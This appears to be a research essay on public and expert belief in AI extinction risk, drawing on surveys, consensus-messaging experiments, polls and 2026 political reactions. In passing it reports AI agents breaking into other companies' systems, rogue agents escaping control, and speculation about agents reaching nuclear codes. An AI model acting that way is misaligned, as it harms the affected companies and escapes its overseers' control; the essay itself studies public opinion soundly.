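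People who work in the field and come to think the danger is small may find it hard to say so. Transformer describes a community in the San Francisco area and London whose members share offices, funders, friends and sometimes partners, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Ahmed and colleagues reached a similar view in a 2024 ethnography of the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings, including the members' heavy reliance on trust and reputation and the risk that everyone comes to think alike. So the same kind of pressure could keep worried people outside the community quiet and keep estimates of the danger high inside it. Nobody has measured how many people either effect involves.

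Many researchers may also keep quiet because they think AI will do more good than harm. In the UCL survey, only 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A single survey can't show whether some researchers are less worried because they are unfamiliar with the arguments, or whether researchers who are already worried are more likely to seek the arguments out. Researchers in one department might become worried after a visiting lecturer explains instrumental convergence, while those in another might read about it because they were already worried. If those who knew the idea were twice as likely to be worried as those who didn't in both departments, the survey results would look the same.

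Temperament could also produce the link without either process. Field cites the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach, which starts from the faults of existing systems, from a philosophical one, which allows reasoning from thought experiments about far more advanced systems. Someone who enjoys thought experiments is more likely both to learn the vocabulary and to find the conclusions convincing.

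To separate these, researchers would need to control who hears the arguments. They could recruit AI researchers who know little about the subject, pay them well so that the uninterested take part, and record their estimates of the risk. They would then randomly assign each participant to a course of about ten hours on the best arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, the best arguments that it won't, or an unrelated technical subject. Everyone would give a new estimate at the end and another a year later.

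If the first course raised estimates a lot and the second hardly lowered them, unfamiliarity would be a good explanation for the low level of concern. If neither had any effect, self-selection or temperament would be a more likely explanation. If each course moved people towards its own conclusion, the study would mainly show that ten hours of one-sided teaching is persuasive. The courses would need many more people than Field had. Suppose that half the researchers would normally put the risk at 10% or more. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in that share to 60%, the organisers would need nearly 400 people in each group.

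To learn who goes into safety work, the organisers would also have to follow a few thousand doctoral students from their first week, before they choose a specialty. If the future safety researchers gave much higher estimates of the risk from the start, self-selection would explain much of the gap. If their estimates matched everyone else's at first and rose only after they joined the field, then either the arguments or their new colleagues persuaded them. The study could also ask students privately whether they had ever kept quiet about AI risk to protect their careers, which would give the first real measure of how many do.

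### Did the minority grow in 2026?

More people warned in public, including the AI company staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But many of them may have been worried for years and signed only when it felt safe.

The number of safety papers is growing too, but the growth increasingly comes from outside the specialist community. In the count of three conferences, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had authors with identifiable ties to safety organisations or funders, compared with only 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026. Concern may have spread to ordinary computer science departments, or safety may have become a routine engineering topic. Someone can work on stopping a chatbot from giving out dangerous recipes without thinking that AI threatens humanity.

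The best evidence would come from asking the same AI researchers the same question anonymously every year and checking how many of them had warned in public. Nobody has yet compared the same researchers before and after the summer of 2026. If their private estimates of the risk had hardly moved while many more of them signed warnings, speaking out would have come to feel safer. If their estimates had risen too, especially among people who don't work on safety, the minority would have grown by persuading colleagues.

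## Whether joint warnings change what people believe

If a joint warning about AI changes people's minds, it does so mainly by showing them that experts are worried. Psychologists have tested this kind of persuasion far more thoroughly on climate change than on AI. In their experiments, they tell some participants, but not others, what share of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet.

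### From agreement to action

The share in these messages is usually 97%. The theory behind them comes from *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015). Most people underestimate how far climate scientists agree. According to the theory, learning the true figure should make them more confident that warming is real and that humans cause it, and more worried about it. Those changes should then make them more willing to support public action. Perceived agreement is called the "gateway" because a change in it is supposed to lead to all the others.

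Any step in this chain can fail. A plumber who thinks climate scientists are split 60–40 may read that 97% agree and not believe it. If he does believe it, he may suspect that they are all wrong. Even if he accepts that they are right, he may oppose a tax on the diesel for his van.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment online with 10,527 people for *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. They measured each effect as the difference between the two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers vary. The last column of the table shows the equivalent share of the comparison group who scored below the average reader of the message. For a message with no effect, this share would be 50%.

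| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message | Share of comparison group outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief in climate change (several measures) | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The last two effects are so small that they could be due to chance. An earlier meta-analysis, *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022), found similar results in 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single message had an effect of 0.55 on perceived agreement and 0.12 on belief in the facts.

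People readily accept that scientists agree, but their own beliefs shift only about a fifth as much as their estimates of scientific agreement, and their policy views hardly shift at all. Supporters of the theory reply that the message influences policy support indirectly, through belief and worry, and that small effects could add up if millions of people hear it repeatedly. Kahan (2017), in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion*, reanalysed the 2015 data and argued that the message had changed people's estimates of scientific agreement without meaningfully changing their own beliefs or the policies they supported. The 27-country results show a small change in beliefs, which supports the theory more than Kahan's reanalysis did, but they agree with him on policy.

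Across the 27 countries, the message worked better on people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned to the right, probably because they had underestimated the agreement most. Some participants also read that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis, but this added nothing to the effect. Joint statements about AI are mostly like this second message, since they tell people how grave experts think the danger is.

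### What visible disagreement does

People rarely see consensus messages in isolation. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) told some Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. They showed others the Oregon Petition, which denies that humans are disrupting the climate and claims more than 31,000 signatories with science degrees. The 97% figure raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points, and the petition lowered them by about nine. Among people who saw both, the two effects cancelled out.

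This is somewhat encouraging for organisers of joint statements, because it shows that a long list of signatures can change what people think experts believe. But this list did so even though it was a poor guide to expert opinion. Few of the signatories studied the climate. The 31,000 names were also a tiny fraction of Americans with science degrees, but readers seldom consider how many people could have signed.

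Dissent can also affect support for policy. In a survey experiment, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest disagreement among scientists made Americans less willing to back environmental measures (*Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy*). Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed similar experiments in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*. They found that reporting an estimate's margin of error usually did no harm and sometimes helped, but showing scientists in conflict tended to weaken the message.

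That is a problem for anyone who wants to publish the disagreement about AI. It suggests that "experts' estimates run from 1% to 25%" may be received better than "Hinton and LeCun disagree", although the estimates vary partly because of disagreements like that one. It doesn't justify hiding the dispute, however. In the climate experiment, the researchers could protect people against the petition by explaining in advance that it was misleading. Nobody could honestly give the same warning about Yann LeCun, who is a real expert and sincere in his views.

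### No equivalent of the 97%

A campaigner can state climate scientists' agreement on the central claim in one sentence with one percentage, but AI researchers disagree about extinction. In the latest AI Impacts survey, half the respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more, while a quarter put it at 1% or less, according to Hanania's figures.

The 97% figure is the share of climate scientists who accept an explanation of warming they have measured. The AI figures are guesses about an event that hasn't happened, and a person who guesses 10% can be very unsure of that number.

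An accurate message could even make people less worried. Consensus messages about climate change work by correcting people's underestimates of how many scientists agree. Learning that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more should likewise alarm someone who assumed that hardly any took it seriously. But it should reassure someone who had seen so many warnings that they thought nearly all researchers expected doom. Nobody can predict which way average concern would move without knowing how many people start with each belief.

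Campaigners would find it easier to cite expert agreement for a milder claim, that society should give AI safety research more priority. About 70% of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey held this view. That is well short of the 97% consensus cited on climate change, and the claim would encourage the public to support research rather than to fear extinction. But researchers agree on it more than they do on the size of the risk.

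### Agreeing with the sentence

In polls, most Americans agree with the 22-word extinction statement. In a 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed. The paper also reports that about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. A student survey and a national poll aren't strictly comparable, but the undergraduates' lower figure is a reason not to assume that educated audiences are easier to convince.

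Rethink Priorities then put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed. The researchers sorted the reasons by theme, and one answer could contain several themes.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
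| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

So only about 7% of everyone surveyed flatly denied that AI would cause extinction. More people objected to ranking AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the statement does. Many said that those dangers were worse, or that climate change, which the statement doesn't mention, was more urgent. Younger people were especially likely to say that other problems mattered more (43.3%, compared with 27.8% of older people). Some of these respondents might support strict regulation of AI and still refuse to rank it with nuclear war.

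Many of those who said "not yet" seemed to think it obvious that we needn't worry about AI until it can kill everyone. They may have had reasons they didn't state, such as confidence that governments would react in time. Rethink Priorities cautions that people don't always know why they hold a view, so answering these objections might not change many minds.

Most of those who agreed with the statement may have thought so already, so their agreement isn't evidence that it persuaded anyone. A better test is whether concern rose after the statement came out on 30 May 2023. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46% of 20,810 American adults surveyed on 3 April were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov repeated the question with 1,989 adults on 20 November, the figure was 43%. A year later, it was 36% in a survey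 of 1,110 adults that used almost the same wording, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

If the statement raised concern, the increase had disappeared within six months. The pause letter appeared before the April poll, so the 46% may include part of its effect. Concern might also have fallen faster without the later warnings. But these figures are hard to reconcile with a large, lasting effect.

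A British poll found a similar result in the week of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when newspapers were full of warnings. Only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* describes this as essentially unchanged from an earlier poll.

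### An article, a video and an hour at Harvard

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of AI's dangers, tested how warnings affect people's beliefs. It recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated again. The material included a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears and a video of Elon Musk. According to the Observatory's *Paper Summary*, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles.

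The participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. After the article or video, the share of people who added AI to their list or moved it higher ranged from 26% to 64% across the groups.

Because everyone saw a warning, nobody can say how many would have changed their answers anyway. A participant who gets the same question before and after an alarming video can also guess which answer the researchers want. However, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included a control group, and their extinction headlines still raised concern about extinction. So a warning probably makes people somewhat more worried for at least a few minutes. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't test how long its effect lasted, though it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

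The Harvard event of March 2026 gave people much more to think about, but the change was no larger. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered a moderator's questions for 35 and the audience's for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 estimated the risk both before and after, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of them gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

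These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. When they arrived, 93% agreed with the extinction statement, and afterwards 96% did. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%, so the hour mainly strengthened an opinion most of them already held. The Dutch and American participants, most of whom had presumably given AI little thought, moved by 6.8 points after one article or video. Neither study had a control group, so the similarity may mean little, but it gives no reason to think a long argument persuades people much better than a short article or video.

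### Belief and mobilisation

Campaigners may care more about whether a warning leads people to act than whether people believe it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about different AI risks with 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

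Trippenbach and his co-authors are open about being advocates. They want the public to demand regulation, they accept that existential risk is real, and they recommend pursuing the same policies by talking about everyday harms. They therefore have a motive to find a message that works, but no obvious motive to find that warnings about extinction don't, since extinction is the danger that most worries their own community. Their result is also narrower than it sounds, because a message can convince people that the danger exists without moving them to write to their representative.

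They offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first explanation relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing views. The theory is a shaky basis for it, because Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings across many laboratories.

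Their own evidence better supports the third explanation. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, a harm that parents can picture happening at home.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample. Trippenbach and colleagues agree that it changed opinion and policy, but argue that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more effective once people have seen AI do serious damage. Their paper dates from November 2025, before the break-ins of 2026.

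None of these studies told a randomly chosen group what share of AI researchers take extinction seriously, as a consensus message would. The people in the videos and headlines spoke for themselves or for nobody in particular, and Soares presented an argument rather than the number of experts who agree. A proper test would give one group the accurate spread of researchers' estimates, another a joint statement with its signatories, and a third an unrelated text. If AI messages changed beliefs as little as climate messages do, with an effect of about 0.1, the test would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change.

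### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the public heard more warnings from inside the AI industry than ever before. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of risking human extinction by racing to build AI that improves itself. His thread on X had more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

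Klainerman, a mathematician who thinks such predictions are irresponsible, expects the story to lead to a movement modelled on climate activism. The Straits Times reports that 69% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown.

The estimates people heard from researchers differed in both size and scope. Hubinger's "more than 10%" sounds like the 10% median in AI Impacts' latest survey, but his figure covered only extinction within the next ten years. Other researchers' public estimates ranged from LeCun's "well below 1%" to Geoffrey Irving's roughly 50%, so readers had no single expert opinion to adopt.

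To see whether opinion moved, one has to compare answers to the same question, asked by the same pollster at different dates. Three American poll questions allow this.

| Question | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: does AI have a negative impact on society? | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (17–20 September 2026) |
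| Reuters/Ipsos, voters only: could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | About the same as now (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) |

On the first question, the share expecting more harm than good rose mostly before the warnings, from 44% in Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) to 55% the following March in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The September figure was 53%, which the pollsters called "little changed". But the question is about daily life, and someone who had just become afraid of extinction might still expect AI to help with everyday tasks.

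The figure for the second question rose three points in a month, to its highest level since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If August's was similar, the margin for the difference is about four points, so the rise could be due to chance or could be the start of a real change.

The third question is the most relevant because it is about humanity's future. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The poll of 3,526 registered voters ended on 5 October, after Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had all spoken. It could detect change on other subjects, since opposition to letting AI choose military targets had risen from 49% to 57% over the same period. But two readings 14 months apart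 can't show what happened in between. Concern could have dropped over the winter and recovered in September. The question was also only about what *could* happen, so people who had already said yes in 2025 had no way to show that they were now more certain.

Other polls suggest more movement. After a survey on 18–21 September, YouGov published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a similar trend in Britain. Neither headline links the rise to the September warnings. In 2023, American liberals were slightly less concerned than conservatives that AI would end humanity. Since then, according to YouGov, concern has risen by 19 points among liberals and barely changed among conservatives (from 45% to 44%). Much of the rise among liberals over those three years may predate September.

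The gap between liberals and conservatives is new and contrasts with the climate experiments, where consensus messages didn't divide people further. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the October poll it describes, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. Republicans may be following Trump, or both groups may be reacting to something unrelated to the warnings, such as companies' plans to build data centres near their homes.

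### Warnings and break-ins together

Even a clear jump in September would not show that the warnings caused it. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and reports about rogue agents were still appearing in the autumn. Quinnipiac conducted one of its 2026 polls before both the break-ins and the warnings and the other after both, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The Reuters/Ipsos comparison between August and September is better, because the break-ins were already public in August. But some people probably first learned of them from September's articles about Coxon.

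Other AI news came out in the same few weeks. On the day Coxon published his thread, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Someone who told a pollster a week later that AI frightened them might have been thinking of Coxon's resignation, the Navier–Stokes announcement or the agents that escaped. Even a daily poll throughout September couldn't have separated the effects of the first two, because they made news on the same day.

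The incidents also helped cause the warnings. Altman's remarks about slowing down followed the July escape, and staff who had worried privately had a new reason to speak. When the same event alarms the public and prompts experts to issue warnings, public concern and warnings rise together even if the warnings persuade nobody.

The two may also depend on each other. A man who hears that a bridge is unsafe may ignore the warning until he sees a crack, but if no engineer had warned him, he may take the crack for a flaw in the paint. If he then stops using the bridge, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of his decision was due to the engineer. The best evidence of this effect would come from people who read about the break-ins in July, dismissed them, and changed their minds in September. To find them, a pollster would have had to interview the same people in both months.

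## Whether those who warn are believed

People can believe a warning and still distrust the person who gives it, for instance because that person could have fixed the problem. Many Americans seem to be in this position over AI. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while only 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 47% were therefore both worried about AI and distrustful of the people who run the companies.

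Distrust may add to the worry, since a dangerous machine is more frightening when the people controlling it seem careless. A low trust score therefore doesn't show that people have stopped listening to warnings.

### Competent but not trusted

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared what Americans think of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. It used national surveys from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, each with more than 1,500 respondents. People rated each kind of science on 13 items, covering whether the scientists were credible, unbiased and prudent, and whether the science corrected its mistakes and did any good. The table gives average ratings for six of the items, from 1 to 5, where higher is always more favourable.

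| Item | AI (2025) | Science in general (2025) | Climate science (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

AI scientists were rated lowest overall, and their ratings had not improved significantly since 2024. People mostly accept that they know their subject. AI scientists scored 0.26 points below scientists in general for competence, but 0.59 points below for trustworthiness.

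Walter and his co-authors attribute the poor result mainly to the belief that AI science has unintended consequences. AI scientists did get their lowest mark there, but they trail scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness. Someone who gives a low mark for unintended consequences is also partly agreeing with the scientists who warn about them. The survey didn't distinguish professors who warn about AI from engineers who build it, and many people may think of the engineers when asked about "AI scientists."

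Other evidence suggests that worry about AI doesn't depend on respect for scientists. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025 and divided them by how much authority they grant to science. Among those who grant it the least, 52.9% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 48.4% of those who grant it the most. Support for AI research differed much more between the two groups (50.2% and 74.9%). The question about risk covered risks of every kind, so the result may not hold for extinction.

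Pollsters seldom ask about academics, company staff and officials separately. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came close in 2018, when they asked Americans whom they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and about half had the same confidence in the American military. Confidence in technology companies was slightly lower, and Facebook ranked last. The survey took place before most people had heard of chatbots, and trusting people to develop AI is different from believing their warnings that it is dangerous.

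Trust in government is divided. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 44% of Americans had a lot or some trust in the country to regulate AI well, and 47% had little or none. By October 2026, most voters wanted new regulations and thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). A voter who distrusts the companies may want the government to restrain them without much faith that it can.

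### "Fringe"

Calling a view fringe implies that few serious people hold it. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who foresaw an AI apocalypse, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

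The label could therefore apply even to a view with famous supporters. Hawking was a physicist and Musk a businessman, and a sceptic could say that neither knew much about machine learning. That reply stopped working in 2023, when Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement, and Hinton's Nobel Prize the following year weakened it further. The surveys matter more than the famous names, because a handful of laureates can share an eccentric opinion. Half the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more, so nobody can fairly say that the field regards the danger as a fantasy.

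The word still fits some of the warnings. Forecasts of near-certain doom are far above most researchers' estimates, and very few researchers name extinction as their main worry. People who warn can also give critics reason to use the word by overstating how far researchers agree with them. On *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a programme on TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey saw about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", but the 10% also covered severe disempowerment.

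Mainstream politicians now repeat the warnings. Walters (2026), in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA*, reports that Jerry Brown, a former governor of California, said in an interview that AI agents might get into the nuclear codes and that terrorists could use AI to make a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions. Opponents have changed their attack accordingly, and now imply that the people giving the warnings are powerful and dishonest rather than a few eccentrics. On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, President Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He has also called the warnings a hoax.

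### "Self-interested"

Critics who say that AI companies gain from alarm mean that the companies may want either publicity or regulation that hurts their competitors, which economists call regulatory capture.

In CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them and compared the request to a Trojan horse. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* takes him to mean that large firms hope for better terms than their rivals. Regulation can favor large firms in this way. A compulsory audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.01% of revenue from a company with $50 billion, but it would close a start-up that earns $4 million.

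Anthropic's political spending gives some support to the charge that AI companies raise alarm to capture their regulators. Anthropic gave about $40 million to groups linked to Public First, a network that campaigns for regulation (unrelated to the polling firm of that name), according to Ynet (2026), an Israeli news site drawing on a Politico investigation. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. But according to the same report, OpenAI co-founded Leading the Future, a $100 million campaign fund meant to deter politicians from slowing AI down. If OpenAI had raised alarm to capture regulators, the fund would have worked against that aim.

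A better test is which rules a company supports. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller competitors are exempt from those duties. That counts against the simple version of the charge, but less against a subtler one, in which the leaders agree to slow down together and nobody behind them is allowed to catch up. Whether a slowdown would stop others from catching up depends on its terms, such as whether weaker laboratories could keep training until they reached the leaders' level.

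The publicity charge is that "our product could end the world" is an excellent advertisement, because it tells investors how powerful the product is. Walters reports that Anthropic's valuation briefly reached $2 trillion in November 2026, two months after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown, so the alarm evidently didn't frighten investors away. This is weak evidence that it attracted them, since shares in AI companies were booming anyway. The publicity has also harmed the industry. Voters have turned against data centres, and three-quarters of Americans distrust the companies' leaders. Amodei told CBS News that for too long "the industry lied to people" about the risks, which makes him look better than his rivals but does little for the industry's reputation.

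Neither charge applies easily to people who lose money by speaking. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic began the warnings of September 2026, left before his equity vested, according to the broadcaster NDTV. Walters describes his former colleagues buying mansions with their equity.

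Academics have less to lose and can gain research grants, invitations and book sales, so they aren't entirely disinterested either. A sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere but no evidence that he is right. A man who sells his house because he expects a flood may still be wrong about the flood.

The same suspicion applies to people who play the danger down. Investors in AI want fewer rules, and so may officials who need the tax revenue. Walters writes that California's government hopes to close its budget deficit partly by taxing people who have grown rich from AI. Disqualifying everyone with a financial interest would leave hardly anyone to speak on either side, but such an interest is a reason to ask for evidence that others can check, such as the records of a break-in or the results of an outside audit.

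### What advocacy costs a scientist

Researchers considering signing a statement often fear that people will stop regarding them as scientists. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017, in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by an invented climate scientist. The post had six versions, ranging from reporting a finding to urging unspecified action or promoting a particular policy.

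The climate scientist's credibility was about equally high in five of the six versions and fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. It didn't fall when he called for equally specific limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, so taking sides on a policy can't explain the drop. Readers may have objected to nuclear power itself, or not expected a climate scientist to recommend it. None of the versions changed people's trust in climate scientists as a group.

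Endorsing a candidate is riskier. The journal *Nature* backed Joe Biden against Donald Trump in 2020. In 2021 Floyd Jiuyun Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans, telling some of them about the endorsement, and published the results in 2023 as *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, and scientists in general somewhat less, than those who did not. They also asked for *Nature*'s articles on vaccines less often when Zhang offered them, although the articles had nothing to do with the election. Biden supporters' trust barely rose. There is little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

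A scientist can also seem political without endorsing anyone. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, a 2018 study, found that describing the risks of a controversial subject could affect how people judged a scientist's politics and credibility.

This evidence suggests that the extinction statement was fairly safe to sign, because it drew attention to a danger without endorsing a policy. A call to prohibit superintelligence is closer to the nuclear case, since it proposes a specific policy that many people may dislike. Campaign spending is probably the riskiest. Ynet reports that four Republican districts targeted by the safety campaign went to the Democrats in November 2026, and a Republican who learns who paid for the advertisements could react much as Trump's supporters did to *Nature*. However, both experiments concern institutions that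 people already had reason to respect, and Anthropic's leaders have less trust to lose than *Nature* did.

### Washington after September

Trump responded to the calls for regulation by saying that AI needs no guardrail except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also argued that limits would let China overtake America, and mocked Amodei for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". His administration already had a poor relationship with Anthropic. The Pentagon had tried to label the company's models a security risk, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). Two weeks later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Amodei, signed a voluntary accord that relies mostly on internal and external auditors.

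Not all Republicans followed Trump. His former chief strategist, Steve Bannon, attended a Washington meeting on controlling AI alongside the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has also broken with the president on AI, according to Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

Ordinary Republicans are about as likely as Democrats to see some danger in AI. Politico asked in September how great the risk was that AI could destroy humanity, and Talking Points Memo found little difference between the parties' answers. Other surveys show that the gap between the parties depends on the question.

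| Opinion | Survey | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues | October 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |

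Most Republicans wanted more regulation even before the summer's break-ins became public. The rise from 53% to 58% could be due to chance, but there is no sign that they were turning against regulation. In the October poll reported by The Pulse of NH, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risk of extinction high, although Politico's respondents in both parties agreed that a risk exists.

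Pollsters have to repeat a question to find out whether liberals and conservatives are moving apart. Answers to YouGov's repeated question about the end of humanity show a gap, which opened because liberals became more worried. The president's talk of a hoax has not visibly made conservatives less worried.

The parties differ more clearly over whom to trust and what to give up. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026 (Axios, 2026). *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that in the Politico poll, Trump's voters were especially keen to keep America's lead over China, and respondents as a whole were split over whether to risk that lead by slowing down. A Republican and a Democrat may both fear AI, but one of them may think it would be worse if China built it.

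When Walter and his colleagues did their surveys, AI was much less divisive than climate change. In 2023, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did on a five-point scale. For AI scientists, the difference was 0.48 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. The researchers described AI as not politicised, "at least yet". Their last survey was in February 2025, long before a president called warnings about AI a hoax.

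### A partisan issue by December?

Democratic politicians are trying to make AI their issue. They spent more than $100 million on advertisements accusing Republicans of being too accommodating to AI companies, Walters reports, and won both houses of Congress in November. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California and a likely presidential candidate, used to resist strict regulation but now attacks Trump for letting AI companies regulate themselves.

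The midterm result doesn't show that voters feared extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* notes that more people named other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living, and that it is hard to tell how much fears about AI itself affected the vote. The Center has an interest in claiming a victory, which makes its caution more credible. Voters were much clearer about data centres, which they opposed in 44 of the 45 local ballots with complete counts. Ynet attributes the campaign's success to turning an abstract fear of extinction into concerns about lost jobs, children's safety and noisy buildings next door. But people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills, so their votes don't show whether they believe warnings from experts such as Geoffrey Hinton.

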